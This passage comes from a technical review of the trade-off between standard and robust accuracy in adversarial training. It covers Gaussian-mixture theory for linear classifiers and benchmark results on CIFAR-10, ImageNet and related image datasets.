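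n · E[(κ − u + G)₊²] ≤ d(1 − u²)

where (·)₊ sets negative values to zero.

### When training succeeds on every example

A training set is separable under attack if some w keeps every attacked margin positive. For an ℓ2 attack and w of length 1, this means that every ordinary margin exceeds ε. Setting κ = ε gives the threshold

δ∗ = max over u of (1 − u²) / E[(ε − u + G)₊²]

When n/d is below δ∗, the training set is separable with probability approaching 1, and when n/d is above δ∗, it is not. The threshold is 3.70 without an attack, 1.51 at ε = 0.5 and 0.72 at ε = 1. (The paper's general formula has a minimum where its own worked examples use, correctly, a maximum.)

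On separable data, making w longer drives the training loss towards zero. Gradient descent then converges in direction to the robust maximum-margin classifier, the shortest w whose attacked margins are all at least 1. The logistic and exponential losses lead to the same direction, so the choice between them doesn't affect accuracy. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi include the hinge loss in this result, but that loss is exactly zero once every attacked margin reaches 1, so gradient descent can stop in a different direction.

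An ℓ2 attack lowers every margin of every unit vector by the same ε, so the maximum-margin direction doesn't change. Standard accuracy is therefore constant in ε as long as the data are separable. The next table lists the values these formulas give, with averaging for comparison.

| n/d | Largest ε with separable data | Standard accuracy, adversarial | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, adversarial | Standard accuracy, averaging | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.3, averaging |
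|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 68.0% | 56.7% | 71.8% | 60.9% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 70.2% | 59.1% | 76.0% | 65.8% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 71.8% | 60.9% | 79.3% | 69.7% |

Averaging is better on both measures in every row. Too much of the length of the maximum-margin classifier's weight vector comes from fitting the training noise. With n = d and ε = 0.76, this classifier labels every training example correctly under attack, but its robust accuracy on new inputs is 41%, which is below chance. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi also find that averaging has higher robust accuracy under ℓ2 attacks. Their simulations, with 400 features and 100 trials per point, nearly match the theoretical curves.

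### Stronger training attacks and the role of the loss

Once the data are no longer separable, the loss has a minimum at a finite w, and different losses generally give different accuracies. The scalar equations then contain a smoothed version of the loss, called its Moreau envelope. In this regime, training against a stronger ℓ2 attack raised standard accuracy at every n/d that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi tested.

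A short argument, not in their paper, explains where the rise leads. A convex loss lies above its tangent at zero, so the average training loss is at least

L(0) + L′(0) · (w·û − ε‖w‖₂)

Since L′(0) is negative, any w with w·û ≤ ε‖w‖₂ does no better than w = 0. The cosine of the angle between the trained w and û must therefore exceed ε/‖û‖₂. As ε approaches ‖û‖₂, w turns towards û, and adversarial training reproduces the averaging rule. When ε exceeds ‖û‖₂, training returns w = 0.

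With n = d, ‖û‖₂ is about 1.41, so standard accuracy stays at 70.2% up to a training budget of 0.77, then rises to 76.0% as the budget approaches 1.41. Robust accuracy at a test budget of 0.3 rises from 59.1% to 65.8% over the same range. The best training budget here is larger than ‖μ‖₂, and no defence beats chance against an attack of size ‖μ‖₂, so the training attack is useful only as a regulariser.

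### Under ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy falls, rises and falls again

For an ℓ∞ adversary, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi drew the entries of μ from a normal distribution with variance 1/d and set the budget per feature to a constant divided by √d. As the training budget grew, standard accuracy fell, then rose, then fell again.

Accuracy first falls while the data are separable. A larger ε favours vectors with a small ℓ1 norm, which put their weight on fewer features even though the signal is spread over all of them. Past the separability threshold, training no longer fits every example, and accuracy recovers as it does under ℓ2 attacks. The final fall resembles the population trade-off, in which the adversary cancels the weaker features. The turning points move with n/d. At n/d = 0.5, the data stayed separable over the whole range of ε, so accuracy only fell.

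Robust accuracy first declines almost linearly. Past the threshold it rises, then either falls or levels off, depending on n/d. For any n/d, adversarial training beats averaging once the ℓ∞ budget is large enough. The damage an ℓ1 adversary can do depends on the classifier's largest single weight. Averaging fails completely against this adversary in high dimension because its largest weight is too far above its typical weight, while adversarial training keeps a useful level of robust accuracy.

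Standard accuracy also falls steadily as the number of features per example grows, under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi did not find the "double descent" seen in many other models, in which test error peaks near the point where the model can fit every example and then declines.

### The best trade-off at a fixed ratio

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi leave open what the best possible trade-off between standard and robust accuracy is at a given n/d, and whether some form of adversarial training attains it for every attack strength. Their theory describes particular training methods, so it doesn't establish what an ideal learner would achieve.

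Both questions have a simple answer in the setting of the paper's simulations, where the clouds are round, the classes are balanced and the means are normally distributed. The following derivation is not in the paper. Given the training set, the learner's best estimate of μ is m = û · n/(n + d), and new inputs follow a Gaussian mixture with means ±m and a covariance very close to the identity. The learner therefore faces a population problem with m in place of the true mean. No method can have a higher robust accuracy, averaged over possible values of μ, than the robust-optimal rule for that mixture.

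Under an ℓ2 attack, the optimal rule has the direction of û, so averaging gives the best standard and robust accuracy. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the optimal rule soft-thresholds m by ε. With n = d and ε = 0.5/√d, the accuracies are as follows.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 76.0% | 62.1% |
| Soft-thresholded estimate | 73.9% | 64.6% |

Soft-thresholding by amounts between zero and ε gives the rest of the Pareto frontier.

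A simple form of adversarial training reaches every point on this frontier. Training with the linear loss and a penalty of half the squared length of w soft-thresholds û by the training budget, as in the earlier example with 101 features. Because m is a shrunken copy of û, the right training budget is (1 + d/n)ε, which is twice ε when n = d. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi likewise find that the best training budget usually differs from the test budget and, in their example, falls as n/d grows.

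The answer depends on the symmetry of the setting. For example, a learner who knows that most means are zero can do better. The derivation above also assumes equal noise in every direction. The later papers on this regime also study particular training methods, so they leave the general questions open.

### When the noise is unequal

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi extend their theorems to clouds that are not round, but only if μ lies along a principal axis. Kumano's condition implies that this restriction excludes every mixture in which unequal noise rotates the boundary under an ℓ2 attack.

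Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, drops that restriction and allows the two classes to have any means of bounded length and different covariances, provided the covariances share their principal axes. Training runs stochastic gradient descent and uses each example only once. As d grows, the loss under attack follows a smooth curve given by a system of differential equations, so the theory predicts accuracy during training as well as at the end. In a related regression problem, Sabelli shows that no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the robust optimum, whereas such a step size exists for ordinary noiseless least squares.

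*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) allows unequal noise in a different model. All inputs come from a single Gaussian centred at zero, and a noisy linear rule with weights θ₀, the "teacher", assigns the labels. The features are divided into blocks, and all features in a block have the same variance, typical teacher weight and exposure to the attack. The defender can choose how strongly to protect each block during training.

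A block's usefulness is the average of y times the block's contribution to the teacher's score θ₀·x. Its robustness is the same average after the worst attack. A quiet block needs larger teacher weights to be as useful as a noisy one, and larger weights let the adversary change the score more. Two blocks can therefore be equally useful while the quieter one is much less robust, like the quiet feature in the Gaussian mixture.

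Tanner and colleagues prove that, with only one kind of feature, the effect of adversarial training on both standard and robust error shrinks at least as fast as d/n, so it makes almost no difference when data are plentiful. This result corresponds to the case of round clouds under an ℓ2 attack.

When two blocks are equally useful but differ in robustness, the choice of defence matters even with unlimited data. Protecting the less robust block more strongly raised standard error and reduced the share of inputs that were classified correctly but that an attack could flip. Robust error, the sum of the two, sometimes fell and sometimes rose. According to a proposition meant to formalise this result, robust error always falls if the test attack is weak enough. That can't be right as stated, because the rise in standard error doesn't depend on the test attack, while the reduction in flippable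 inputs shrinks to zero as that attack weakens.

Some directions can be defended without loss of accuracy. When the attack was concentrated on features that were on average perpendicular to θ₀, training against a strong enough attack reduced robust error to the standard error. The labels don't depend on these features, so any weight on them is estimation error. When the attack was aligned with θ₀, robust error was lowest at one particular training attack strength, which a defender would have to find by validation.

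In a Gaussian mixture, the Bayes weights Σ⁻¹μ correspond to θ₀. Defending a feature can therefore reduce standard accuracy even if the feature's mean is the same in both classes, as with the noise-cancelling feature in the earlier example with two correlated features.

Simulations with 1,000 features agreed well with the theory of Tanner and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 and the clothing images in FashionMNIST, they found two defences effective. One protected all directions equally, and the other protected each direction in inverse proportion to its variance. They compared training attacks of different strengths, tuning an ordinary ℓ2 penalty for the lowest standard error at each strength. The results still differed between strengths, so adversarial training in this model is not equivalent to adding an ℓ2 penalty.

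### Which norm to penalise

Besides choosing a training budget, a defender can penalize the size of w. Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, compute which norm the penalty should use. The labels again come from a teacher, and the inputs are isotropic Gaussian when the attack is measured in an ℓp norm.

Under an ℓ∞ attack, with the strength of each penalty tuned, the ℓ1 penalty gave lower robust error than the ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties when data were scarce. The ℓ1 norm is the dual of the attack's norm. Its advantage over the ℓ2 penalty is largest when the attack budget is large and n/d is small. This advantage comes from stability under attack. As n/d goes to zero, the share of inputs that are classified correctly but can be flipped vanishes only with the ℓ1 penalty. That stability has limited value in this limit, because a classifier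 trained on almost no data is right only half the time.

At n = d, the ℓ2 norm is the best penalty without an attack, and the best order decreases smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the budget ε grows. At intermediate budgets, an order between 1 and 2 gives lower robust error than either ℓ1 or ℓ2. For attacks that are stronger in some directions than in others, penalising the corresponding dual norm was again best, and its advantage grew with the budget.

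In models with teacher labels, a perturbation can move an input across the true boundary, so robust error also counts perturbations that should change the label. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) derives exact limits for robust training against attacks that leave the true label unchanged.

Vilucchio and colleagues name non-linear models as the next step, particularly random-features models, which are two-layer neural networks with a fixed random first layer. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi had suggested the same extension, and they report that Hassani and Javanmard carried it out for regression in 2022. The extension to classification, where the mixture results would be most useful, remains to be done.

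### An adversary who shifts the whole distribution

So far, every test input has had the same perturbation budget. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, let the adversary replace the test distribution with any other within a Wasserstein distance of ε. In the version they analyse, labels stay fixed and inputs can move by an average squared distance of at most ε². Their result is at the population level.

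The adversary can now leave most inputs alone and save the budget for those near the boundary. Against a linear classifier, the best attack moves every correctly classified input within some distance of the boundary onto it, where it counts as an error. In the earlier example with round clouds, ‖μ‖₂ = 2 and ε = 0.5, robust accuracy was 93.3% when each input could move by 0.5. With the same ε as a Wasserstein budget, the adversary can flip all inputs up to 1.43 from the boundary, and robust accuracy falls to 71.7%. (These figures follow from the definition. The printed formula for the robust error has an extra factor of two, which has the same effect as a budget √2 times as large.)

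The classifier's robust error depends only on its signal-to-noise ratio and the ratio of √(wᵀΣw) to the dual norm of w. Raising either lowers the error. For round clouds and an ℓ2 distance, the second ratio is the same for every w. The Bayes direction is then best on both measures, and the frontier is a single point, as it was when each input had its own budget.

In the earlier analysis, the same two quantities determined robust accuracy for other norms, so the best compromises between them are also the same directions. With round clouds and an ℓ∞ distance, for instance, these directions are soft-thresholded versions of μ. Changing the adversary changes how much robust accuracy each direction gives and which one a defender should pick at a given ε.

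Mehrabi and colleagues plot the frontier for ten features. It lengthens as the budget grows, and correlation between features shifts it in ways that depend on how μ lies relative to the noise. They trace it by minimising weighted sums of the standard and robust errors, because they treat the 0–1 loss, which counts errors, as convex in w. It isn't, so this method can miss parts of the frontier.

A year later, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2022) still described the trade-off under Wasserstein attacks as poorly understood, and credited earlier work with characterizing the frontier only for squared losses.

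## Image classifiers: how far the Gaussian account carries

The distribution of photographs is unknown, so researchers can only train networks with and without an attack and compare their accuracy on test images. This comparison measures the loss of standard accuracy but doesn't show whether the loss is unavoidable for that data distribution or due to inadequate training.

Most of these experiments use ℓ∞ attacks. Their budgets are given in 255ths because colour values in stored images are whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change every colour value by up to eight steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

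### Early measurements

Tsipras and colleagues trained a residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table gives the network's accuracy for several training budgets. Each attack in the table is as strong as the one used in training.

| Norm and budget | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
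|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.2% (ordinary training) | – | – |
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |
| ℓ2, 20/255 | 91.8% | 45.6% | 84.7% |
| ℓ2, 80/255 | 88.4% | 8.8% | 68.7% |
| ℓ2, 320/255 | 75.8% | 3.3% | 39.8% |

On MNIST's handwritten digits, adversarial training reduced standard accuracy much less. Standard accuracy was 99.3% with ordinary training, 99.4% after adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and 97.4% at 0.3.

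The ℓ2 rows don't fit the simplest Gaussian case. With balanced classes, spherical Gaussians and unlimited data, training against an ℓ2 adversary doesn't lower standard accuracy, but here accuracy fell by 16 points at a budget of 320/255. Either the image classes are far from spherical Gaussians or the drop has another cause, such as limited data.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 existing networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks' standard accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 82.7%. For each one, the researchers searched for the smallest change that would make it output a randomly chosen wrong label. They then fitted a curve to six networks on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and robustness:

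smallest ℓ∞ change ≈ 0.062 + 0.029 · ln(standard error)

Halving the standard error therefore lowers the required change by about 0.02. The fitted change is 0.038 for AlexNet, which has 56.9% accuracy, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has 82.7%. The smallest ℓ2 changes followed the same kind of curve. Su and colleagues suggest that a network can gain accuracy by becoming more sensitive to fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and that this sensitivity makes it easier to fool. In the Gaussian account, relying on weak signals can likewise raise accuracy while making the classifier easier to fool.

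The curve leaves out 12 of the 18 networks, though. One small network with only 59.1% accuracy was among the easiest to fool, and architecture mattered more to robustness than size. The study also didn't train any architecture both with and without adversarial training, so it can't measure how much adversarial training lowers standard accuracy.

### The cost for a fixed architecture

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The robust models come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. RobustBench doesn't list the ordinary counterparts, so Bunzel took their accuracies from papers and public model collections. For 90 of the robust models, he found a figure that he counts as a direct match for the architecture. The table covers only these 90 and gives changes in percentage points.

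| Images | Norm and budget | Models | Mean change in standard accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 | −15.8 to −2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 | −7.0 to −0.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 | −21.5 to −6.9 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 | −20.5 to +0.4 |

These numbers come from the paper's tables. Some of its figure captions do not match them. One caption gives a standard accuracy below 64% for every robust CIFAR-10 model, although the mean in the tables is 87.5%.

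The true loss in standard accuracy may be larger than the table shows. About a quarter of the robust models in the two CIFAR ℓ∞ groups used extra training data, which tends to raise their accuracy. For some ImageNet architectures, the table uses the ordinary model's accuracy under an older training recipe, although a better one exists. Some of the robust ImageNet networks also have a modified first stage. Either of these ImageNet differences could explain why one robust model beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points.

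The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the collection has 93.6% standard accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. At the same budget, the network of Tsipras and colleagues had 14 points less standard accuracy and 33 points less robust accuracy. The data therefore can't have forced most of the older network's drop in standard accuracy. The newer model is 6.4 points short of perfect standard accuracy, so a classifier with 75.3% robust accuracy needs to give up at most that much.

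At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the mean standard accuracy of robust ImageNet models also rose, from 62.6% for models published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, the latest year Bunzel covers. Some of that rise comes from better architectures, which help ordinary models too.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that robustness need not reduce accuracy on image data. If images from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, an adversary with budget ε can't move two of them to the same point, so one classifier can be perfectly accurate with and without an attack. They measured these distances in four datasets, including Restricted ImageNet, which contains a subset of the ImageNet classes. All distances are in the ℓ∞ norm.

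| Images | Usual budget ε | Required distance 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Each distance is between images with different labels. The SVHN distances exclude three of the 73,257 training images because of a duplicate with conflicting labels and a very noisy picture. Restricted ImageNet had a few similar cases.

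If any two classes are at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives a robust classifier. When an adversary moves an input by less than r, the input is still less than r from its own class and, by the triangle inequality, more than r from every other class, so the classifier still gets it right. The classifier's scores also change gradually with the input, a property called local Lipschitzness.

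Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and attribute it to current training methods. They point out that the classes in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, unlike those in image datasets, are not separated by a minimum distance, because the normal distributions have unbounded tails and the strong feature sometimes indicates the wrong class.

### What separated samples leave open

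The measurements cover particular sets of images, while the proof covers every image the distribution can produce. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap but argue that any images from different classes that are close together are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high robust accuracy on those sets should still be possible.

A calculation that is not in their paper shows how little a separated sample can prove. In the earlier example of the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with 10,000 weak features and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. A sample of 50,000 inputs from this model, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, would contain roughly 625 million pairs of inputs from different classes. The two inputs in such a pair differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and their ℓ∞ distance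 is at least the largest of those 10,000 differences. The chance that a given pair is less than 4 apart is below 10⁻²⁰, so almost certainly no pair in the sample is that close.

The required distance is only 0.12, so the sample would easily pass the test even though the distribution has a severe trade-off. A classifier that memorised the sample could be perfectly robust on it but would fail on new inputs.

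The distances alone can't show whether image classes overlap. Real classes may well be separated, since pixels are far from independent and people rarely disagree about what a clear photograph shows. Yang and colleagues also cite work that used the optimal transport method of Bhagoji and colleagues and found a minimum robust error of zero on standard datasets, but those estimates also depend on finite sets of images.

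Even if a perfect classifier exists, a learner may not find it. The classifier in the proof is defined using every image in each class. A learner with a finite sample can only use the nearest training example, and a test image that is far from the training images of other classes may be even farther from those of its own. In the spherical Gaussian model, finding a robust classifier can take many more examples than finding an accurate one. Tsipras and colleagues had also noted that, even where a perfect classifier exists, networks may get their accuracy from non-robust features, in which case robust training would still lower that accuracy.

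### Accurate on training images, less so on new ones

The experiments of Yang and colleagues do point to a problem with learning. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of training images when they were unaltered and 93.5% under attack. On test images, it scored 83.5% and 43.5%. The ordinarily trained network correctly classified 93.8% of unaltered test images. Adversarial training therefore lowered standard accuracy by about ten points on new images, but hardly at all on training images.

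A shortage of data would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't rule out a trade-off inherent in the data distribution, because a flexible network can fit its training set even when the classes overlap, as the maximum-margin classifier did in high dimensions.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. At the same budget, the adversarially trained network's standard accuracy rose from 83.5% to 85.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 91.7% to 93.1% on SVHN. Ordinary networks with dropout reached 93.9% and 96.7%, so most of the accuracy gap remained.

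### TRADES: a dial between two errors

A defender can also choose how much standard accuracy to give up. TRADES, a training method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts from the identity

robust error = standard error + boundary error

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right until an adversary perturbs them. TRADES replaces both errors on the right with smooth losses and minimises the average of

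loss on the unaltered input + β × largest change in output that the adversary can cause

The second term doesn't use the true label. It penalises the network for changing its output, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Counting errors directly shows how the dial works. Since the boundary error is the robust error minus the standard error, the quantity to minimise is

(1 − β) × standard error + β × robust error

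At β = 0 the defender minimises only the standard error, and at β = 1 only the robust error. Values in between give points on the Pareto frontier. Above 1, the weight on the standard error is negative, and the defender gives up both standard and robust accuracy for stability. A classifier that always gives the same answer, for example, has no boundary error. With smooth losses, the point beyond which both accuracies fall may not be at 1, and β values up to 6 are common, but a large enough β still lowers both.

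Yang and colleagues trained networks with three values of β. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then robust accuracy under a ten-step ℓ∞ attack.

| β | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | Restricted ImageNet, ε = 0.005 | MNIST (smaller network), ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0%, 43.7% | 92.3%, 79.9% | 99.3%, 96.6% |
| 3 | 85.6%, 46.6% | 90.8%, 82.3% | 99.0%, 96.7% |
| 6 | 84.5%, 48.6% | 88.9%, 82.1% | 97.5%, 93.7% |

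On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 1 to 3 lowered standard accuracy and raised robust accuracy, and raising it further improved neither. On MNIST, β = 6 lowered both accuracies. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 3 increased both, so the network trained with β = 1 was not on the frontier.

Training on a mix of unaltered and attacked images is a simpler way to adjust the tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues used half of each on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, standard accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7% and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

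A defender can also train with a smaller budget, which in the Gaussian model means soft-thresholding by less than the adversary's ε. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, give figures that allow a comparison with TRADES. On CIFAR-10, TRADES with a weight of 0.2 gave 91.5% standard accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy at a test budget of 2/255. Adversarial training at 2/255 gave 91.1% and 79.3%. (These budgets are evidently ℓ∞, because an ℓ2 change of 8/255 would be too small to bring an ordinary network to 0%, as it does here.)

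### Two methods from 2026

Wang and colleagues, whose Gaussian theorem came up earlier, found that weakening the attack on training images close to the decision boundary barely affected robustness but could raise standard accuracy. Their method weakens the attack on these images and also encourages the network's output to vary smoothly between two perturbed versions of an image. With ResNet-18, it raised standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.9% to 83.7%, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%. The attacks are ℓ∞, with a default budget of 8/255. An ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reached 95.1% standard accuracy in Hou and Liu's experiments, so most of the loss in standard accuracy remains.

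Hou and Liu give the network the budget as an extra input, which a small added module uses to adjust the network's internal signals. They train it on budgets from 0 to 8/255. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 has 93.9% standard accuracy when the input budget is 0, and 45.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 when the input budget matches.

These two figures come from different settings of the network. When the stated budget is 0 but the attack uses 8/255, robust accuracy is only 11.7%. With the stated budget fixed at 8/255, standard accuracy is 87.4% and robust accuracy is 45.2%, compared with 84.1% and 43.1% for ordinary adversarial training. A defender who doesn't know whether an attack is under way gets this smaller improvement.

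The Gaussian account allows for such a network. The best boundary depends on the budget, so a defender who knows the budget can use the best boundary for it. In practice, the method doesn't always match separately trained networks. On Tiny ImageNet with WideResNet-28-10, a larger network, the method reached 21.8% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 39.6% for a network trained only at that budget.

### How the cost grows with the budget

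Hou and Liu also trained separate networks at each budget, so we can check how the loss of standard accuracy grows with the budget. The table gives the loss in percentage points relative to ordinary training of the same network.

| Images and network | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
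| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 18.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-28-10 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 10.0 |

The loss grows with the budget in every row, as the Gaussian account predicts. From 2/255 upwards, though, doubling the budget multiplies the loss by only 1.4 to 2.3. In the Gaussian model, the loss is proportional to ε² for small budgets, so doubling the budget multiplies it by 4.

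The ε² bounds probably don't apply at these budgets. For independent features of equal noise, one of their conditions is that the attack removes at most half of the Bayes classifier's signal-to-noise ratio. Using the ordinary ResNet-18 in place of the Bayes classifier gives a rough check on images. Its standard accuracy of 95.1% corresponds to a ratio of 1.65, and keeping half of that ratio would require an accuracy of at least about 80% under attack. Its accuracy falls to 57.9% at 1/255, the smallest budget tested, and to 8.9% at 2/255. The comparison is crude because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and the network is not a linear rule, but the shortfall is large.

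At larger budgets, the loss in a Gaussian mixture can also grow more slowly than ε². In the example with one loud and one quiet feature, the loss was 4.8 points at an ℓ2 budget of 0.40 and 5.4 points at 0.78, because the boundary had almost finished turning. A large loss that grows slowly is therefore compatible with the Gaussian account, but it is equally compatible with a shortage of data, and the table can't separate the two. However, the loss on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 11.0 points for one network and 9.0 for the other. The distribution and the adversary are the same for both, so at least some of the loss depends on the network and its training.

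### Weak features and uneven losses

The most direct evidence that robust training discards weak features still comes from the linear classifier for fives and sevens, and the evidence for deep networks is indirect. Tsipras and colleagues mapped the pixels to which a network's loss is most sensitive, and these maps matched the object's visible features much better in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. In Hou and Liu's network, raising the stated budget from 0 to 8/255 shrank the reported signal multiplier in all 16 layers, by up to 3.5%. The Gaussian rule predicts shrinkage, but we can't tell from one number per layer whether the weak features shrink most.

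Image classifiers fit another prediction less well. The model of Tsipras and colleagues implies that a perturbation that fools one ordinarily trained classifier should fool the rest. Su and colleagues tested 306 pairs of ImageNet networks. With a multi-step ℓ∞ attack at a budget of 0.3, perturbations made for one network fooled networks of the same family almost every time, but often failed on other architectures. Perturbations made for the older, simpler VGG family were an exception and fooled many other architectures. Single-step attacks also transferred between networks better than multi-step ones. Ordinarily trained networks seem to share some fragile features, but many other fragile features depend on the architecture.

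The Gaussian account also predicts uneven accuracy losses across classes, which Xu and colleagues observed in image classifiers. The larger losses on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 could mean that classes lose more accuracy when they are close together, like the middle class in the three-class mixture. CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class, which could have the same effect. The benchmark figures can't distinguish between these explanations because they average over all classes. Yang and colleagues suggest a stricter test, which would require a robust model to keep its accuracy on each class separately.
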